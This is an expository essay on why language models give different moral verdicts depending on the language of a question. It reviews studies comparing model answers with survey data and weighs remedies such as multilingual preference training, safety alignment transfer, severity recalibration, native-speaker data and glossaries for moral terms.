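Suppose a man writes that his brother has sworn to kill their sister for leaving her husband, and asks whether he should stay out of it. Consistency works well if the model tells him in every language to warn her and get help, but a model that advised silence in every language would be just as consistent. Community fit works badly where most people excuse such killings, because the model would excuse them too, even though the sister belongs to the same community and presumably disagrees. Bounded variation keeps the verdict the same across languages but lets the practical advice differ, since in some places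 the police might send her back to her family.

A duty to support parents is a harder case. A woman can afford to send her retired parents a fifth of her pay, and they could manage without it. In one family, the parents expect the money because they spent their savings on her education when everyone assumed that she would support them later. In another, they have good pensions and would find the money embarrassing. A single verdict for both families would be wrong for one of them. Community fit does better, but it treats the majority's view as settled, and she may be asking because she doubts it. Under bounded variation, the model could tell her which expectations it has assumed and how the answer would change without them. It would also keep a limit, for example that she need not go hungry or move back in with a violent father.

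For politeness, fitting the norms of the local community seems like the right standard. If a student emails a professor in Spanish using *tú*, the informal word for "you," few people in Madrid would mind, but many professors in Bogotá would expect the formal *usted*. A model that gave the same advice for both cities would be consistent but unhelpful.

In the last two cases, however, the right answer depends on the family or the city, not on the language of the question. If the student in Bogotá asked for advice in English, the answer should still be *usted*. Once it is clear where a case happens and what the people expect of each other, even a supporter of community fit has little reason to want the verdict to change with the language. By this test, the model that cited "Chinese family culture" against the couple who showered together made a mistake, because nothing in the post indicated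 that the family was Chinese.

### Language is a poor guide to community

Users often don't say where they live, and a model may then treat their language as a clue, though it is a weak one. Vicario and colleagues list the languages used in two large international surveys of values. Interviewers used only Spanish in 12 countries and territories, from Mexico to Argentina, and only Arabic in seven, including Lebanon, Libya and Morocco. They used English for all the interviews in Britain, 98% in the United States, 86% in Kenya, 81% in Singapore and 55% in Nigeria.

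The woman with retired parents could be writing in English from any of these places. Singapore law lets elderly parents who can't support themselves claim maintenance from their children, while Britain has no such law. A model that relies on language alone has to give her the same answer in both countries. It will also misjudge migrants, and people who prefer to discuss family troubles in a language their family can't read.

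### Answers that vary without matching anyone

Vicario and colleagues tested whether a model's answers in a language match those of the people who speak it. They used 13 questions, found in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, about whether actions such as cheating on taxes or getting divorced are ever justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked GPT-4o mini each question ten times in each language and averaged the answers. They calculated a score for each of about 90 countries and territories by weighting each language by its share of the country's survey interviews. In Kenya's score, for example, the English answer counts for 86% and the Swahili answer for 14%.

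To measure how far apart two countries are, they used

d(a, b) = √[ ((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²) / n ]

where a and b are the countries' average answers to the n questions they share. Two countries that differ by three points on a quarter of the questions and agree on the rest are 1.5 apart. Vicario and colleagues calculated this distance once from people's answers and once from the model's, and subtracted the second from the first. A positive result means that the model's answers bring the two countries closer together.

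The model's answers varied considerably between languages, but the languages with similar answers did not clearly belong to the same families. The answers matched people's best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The distances between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world mostly shrank, while distances within each group tended to grow slightly, except between countries that share a language. The paper shows most of these results in charts without giving exact figures. They differed by subject:

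| Subject | The model's answers compared with people's |
|---|---|
| Benefit fraud, fare dodging, tax cheating, bribery | Much stricter, with very little variation between countries |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries |
| Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting than people outside WEIRD countries, mixed within them |
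| Political violence | Generally more accepting, with more variation between countries |

The paper is inconsistent about the second group. According to its results section, the model is more restrictive than people outside WEIRD countries, but according to its discussion, the model's answers moved toward the WEIRD range, where people accept these behaviors more, which would make the model more permissive. The discussion's account fits the clustering better. The finding on political violence depends on one question, and people answering it may imagine anything from a broken window to a bombing.

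The method produces some of the convergence. Countries where interviewers used only Spanish all receive the same model score, so the distance between Mexico and Uruguay is zero whatever the model answers. Kenya similarly ends up close to Britain. A shared language can't explain the convergence between countries such as Thailand and Denmark. But the study tested one small model from 2024, and because it didn't reword the questions, it can't show how much of the variation comes from language rather than phrasing.

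The results still count against treating variation across languages as a sign of cultural adaptation. GPT-4o mini's answers varied between languages, but they did not closely match those of most of the communities that speak them. Naming the user's country might help, but Wedgwood and colleagues found that this did not always bring answers closer to those of people there.

### Matching remedies to causes

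A remedy should fit both the cause of a difference and the standard the developer has chosen. These are the main candidates for the causes already discussed:

| Suspected cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Post-training mostly in English | Preference training in several languages, or transfer of alignment from English |
| Different habits when reasoning in another language | Training on reasoning in that language |
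| A general tendency to be harsher or milder in one language | Adjusting severity |
| Weak language skills or little local knowledge | Native-language data |
| A moral word with the wrong or an unclear meaning | A glossary, or a short explanation of the word |

### Ranking answers in two languages

Preference training shows a model better and worse answers and makes the better ones more likely. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, extend this to pairs of languages. They start with an English question that has a good and a bad answer, and translate all three into, say, Swahili. For the Swahili question, the model then learns to rank the four answers in this order: good Swahili, good English, bad Swahili, bad English. An answer y to a question x gets the score

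s(y) = β log[ P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x) ]

where P_old is the probability that the model gave the answer before this training, P_new is its current probability, and β is a constant. For every pair in which answer i should rank above answer j, training tries to reduce the penalty

w log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The weight w depends on the positions of the two answers in the ranking. Before weighting, the penalty is about 0.13 if the better answer scores two points higher and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

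Lee and colleagues trained three models in this way on about 2,700 examples per language. A GPT-5 model compared their answers with those of versions that had only learned to imitate good answers. These are the percentages of comparisons that Llama 3 8B won, adjusted for length:

| Language | Standard preference training | Training with the four-answer ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 60.2 | 62.5 |
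| Indonesian | 59.2 | 68.0 |
| Korean | 65.0 | 68.5 |
| Swahili | 46.2 | 61.8 |
| Bengali | 34.8 | 53.9 |

The gains were largest in Swahili and Bengali, where standard training had left the model worse than the version it was compared with. But the test measured the general quality of answers, so it is unknown whether the method makes moral verdicts more alike.

If it does, the shared verdicts will probably be those of the English data. *CAPO* (2025) warns that translated preferences often carry over biases from the source language. If the preferred answer in English is that a daughter owes her parents nothing, the model learns to rank the Swahili translation of that answer first. This would improve consistency but could worsen community fit.

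### Transferring alignment from English

Other methods don't need translated answers. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets a request in a language where the model behaves safely, usually English, and the student gets the same request in another language and is trained to respond as the teacher does. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to ordinary training that pushes a model's internal representations of a prompt and its translations to point in the same direction. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues focus on the middle layers, where representations depend more on meaning than on language. They attribute unsafe answers in smaller languages to safety training that is tied to the larger languages, even though the model understands the request.

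It is less clear how consistent such training makes a model across languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a dataset on refusals in 12 European languages. It describes this consistency as a key challenge and notes that little work evaluates it systematically.

These methods are well suited to limits that should be the same in every language. For example, a model that refuses in English to help a man find the sister he has threatened should also refuse in Bengali. The methods are riskier for questions about duty to parents, because making the Bengali answer follow the English one can carry over an English-speaking family's expectations along with the safety rules.

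*MET* (2026) provides some of the only direct evidence on moral reasoning. It trained a small Qwen model on moral reasoning in one language at a time and tested it in six. Training in Korean raised the Hindi F1 score by 2.1 points, and training in Hindi did the same for Korean. Training in Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8, and training in Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4. Korean and Hindi both put the verb last, while Korea and China share a Confucian heritage, so the paper concludes that similar grammar helps transfer and similar culture does not. This conclusion is tentative because the differences are small and involve few languages. Training in English or Chinese also lowered the model's score in that same language. Higher F1 scores don't show that the model's verdicts became more alike across languages.

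A cheaper option is to translate each request into English before the model judges it. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) notes that this can alter or lose the user's intent. It would also put moral words through another translation. If the translator turned a complaint that a son is not *xiao* into a complaint that he is disrespectful, the model would judge his manners, not whether he looks after his parents.

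### Changing how the model reasons

Since the reasoning language affects verdicts, a developer might let users write in Chinese but make the model reason in English. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this would solve only part of the problem. Among cases whose verdict differed between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions, about half of the Reddit cases and 41% of the Chinese cases flipped when only the story's language changed and also when only the reasoning language changed. Making the model reason in English would not prevent the flips caused by the story's language. Telling models to keep their English moral standards while answering in Chinese also removed only some of the differences.

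Al Sahili, in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* (2026), tried the opposite approach, translating the reasoning in the safety training examples as well as the prompts. In this small experiment, this worked better than English-only training, often even on English tests. That is encouraging for safety, but someone would have to repeat the experiment with everyday moral cases to find out whether such training also reduces the leniency in Chinese.

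### Adjusting severity

If a model's priorities stay the same between languages and only its severity changes, retraining may be unnecessary. Li and colleagues propose recalibration but did not test it. A developer could have the model give blame scores to the same few hundred cases in both languages, calculate the average difference, and move the threshold for "wrong" in one language by that amount. For the invented model that adds one point to every score in its second language, raising the threshold there from 5 to 6 would make every verdict match the one in its first language.

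Real models would benefit less, because their verdicts flip in both directions. Making every model stricter in Chinese could at best correct the flips toward leniency. That would leave about a third of the flips that Li and colleagues counted when models switched to Chinese reasoning, and it could create new ones. Each model would also need its own adjustment, because GLM's basic severity on the Reddit cases rose from −0.91 in English to −0.49 in Chinese, while Ernie's fell sharply.

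The developer must also choose a target level of severity. Matching the Chinese verdicts to the English ones makes English the standard, but the English verdicts were milder than those of Reddit's users. On the Chinese cases, the models condemned 29.7% of authors on average, compared with 50% in the human labels. Adjusting severity also can't correct a model that treats loyalty as a reason for silence in one language and for disclosure in another.

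### Asking native speakers

Where the cause is missing local knowledge, the obvious remedy is to collect it from people who have it. Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, gathered 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Native speakers rated possible answers from 1 to 10 for how well they fit local expectations. The researchers then trained models to prefer the highest-rated answer to each question over the lowest-rated one. These are average scores on questions about social norms, before and after training:

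| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.55 → 7.90 | 6.33 → 6.93 | 5.67 → 5.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.62 → 5.36 | 2.87 → 3.70 | 2.47 → 2.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.48 → 7.66 | 5.44 → 5.55 | 4.13 → 4.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.93 → 4.53 | 2.03 → 2.46 | 2.40 → 2.43 |

All twelve scores rose, but each depends on only 30 test questions, so the smallest gains may be due to chance. Native data often worked better than translated data. Across all types of question, Gemma's Chinese score rose from 6.49 to 6.90 with native preferences and fell to 6.38 with a translated English collection. But for Llama in Arabic, the two worked equally well.

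Training on more text in the language helped far more than training on people's preferences. Llama's overall Japanese score was 2.63. It rose to 3.11 with Guo and colleagues' preference data, 5.69 with extra training on Japanese text, and 6.01 with both. A model apparently needs some information about a society before training on people's ratings can improve its choice of answers. Later training still matters. Jain and Chopra compared two models that different companies had built from the same Mistral model, and found that one gave its best answers in English and Hindi, and the other in English, Chinese and Portuguese.

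Native data is the natural remedy for anyone who wants a model to fit a community. It may be enough for rules of politeness, but nobody has yet shown that it changes moral verdicts or makes them fit a community better. The main group of annotators for Arabic consisted of two people, who can hardly represent all Arabic speakers from Morocco to Iraq. The test measured whether answers were culturally appropriate and did not cover moral questions such as who was to blame in a quarrel.

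### Glossaries for moral words

None of these methods checks how a model uses *xiao* or *bu daode*. Developers could check this against a glossary, somewhat like the rules that the Tibetan court and Chinese translators made for difficult terms. For each important moral word, native speakers would record typical cases, what people infer from the word, how the value ranks against others and what it leads people to do. Developers could also give these entries to the systems that translate training data, so that "respect" doesn't become "filial piety" throughout the data. When a user's question contains one of the words, they could add a short gloss, such as "*xiao* means the care and devotion that children owe their parents".

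There is almost no evidence about how much a gloss would help. The nearest measurement is from Li and colleagues, who split "authority" into *xiao* and *zhong* (loyalty to institutions) and improved their predictions of the models' verdicts by only 0.004 AUROC. But the split changed the researchers' categories, not the text the model reads, as a gloss would.

Researchers could easily test whether unclear words cause some of the differences. They could give a model a set of Chinese family quarrels with and without a gloss for *xiao*, and the same quarrels in English with *xiao* left untranslated and explained. If unclear words are a cause, the gloss should bring the Chinese and English verdicts closer together in the quarrels where the word appears and have no effect on the rest. Researchers would also need to test the gloss with readers in several places, since students in Hong Kong and Beijing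 disagree about what *bu daode* covers.
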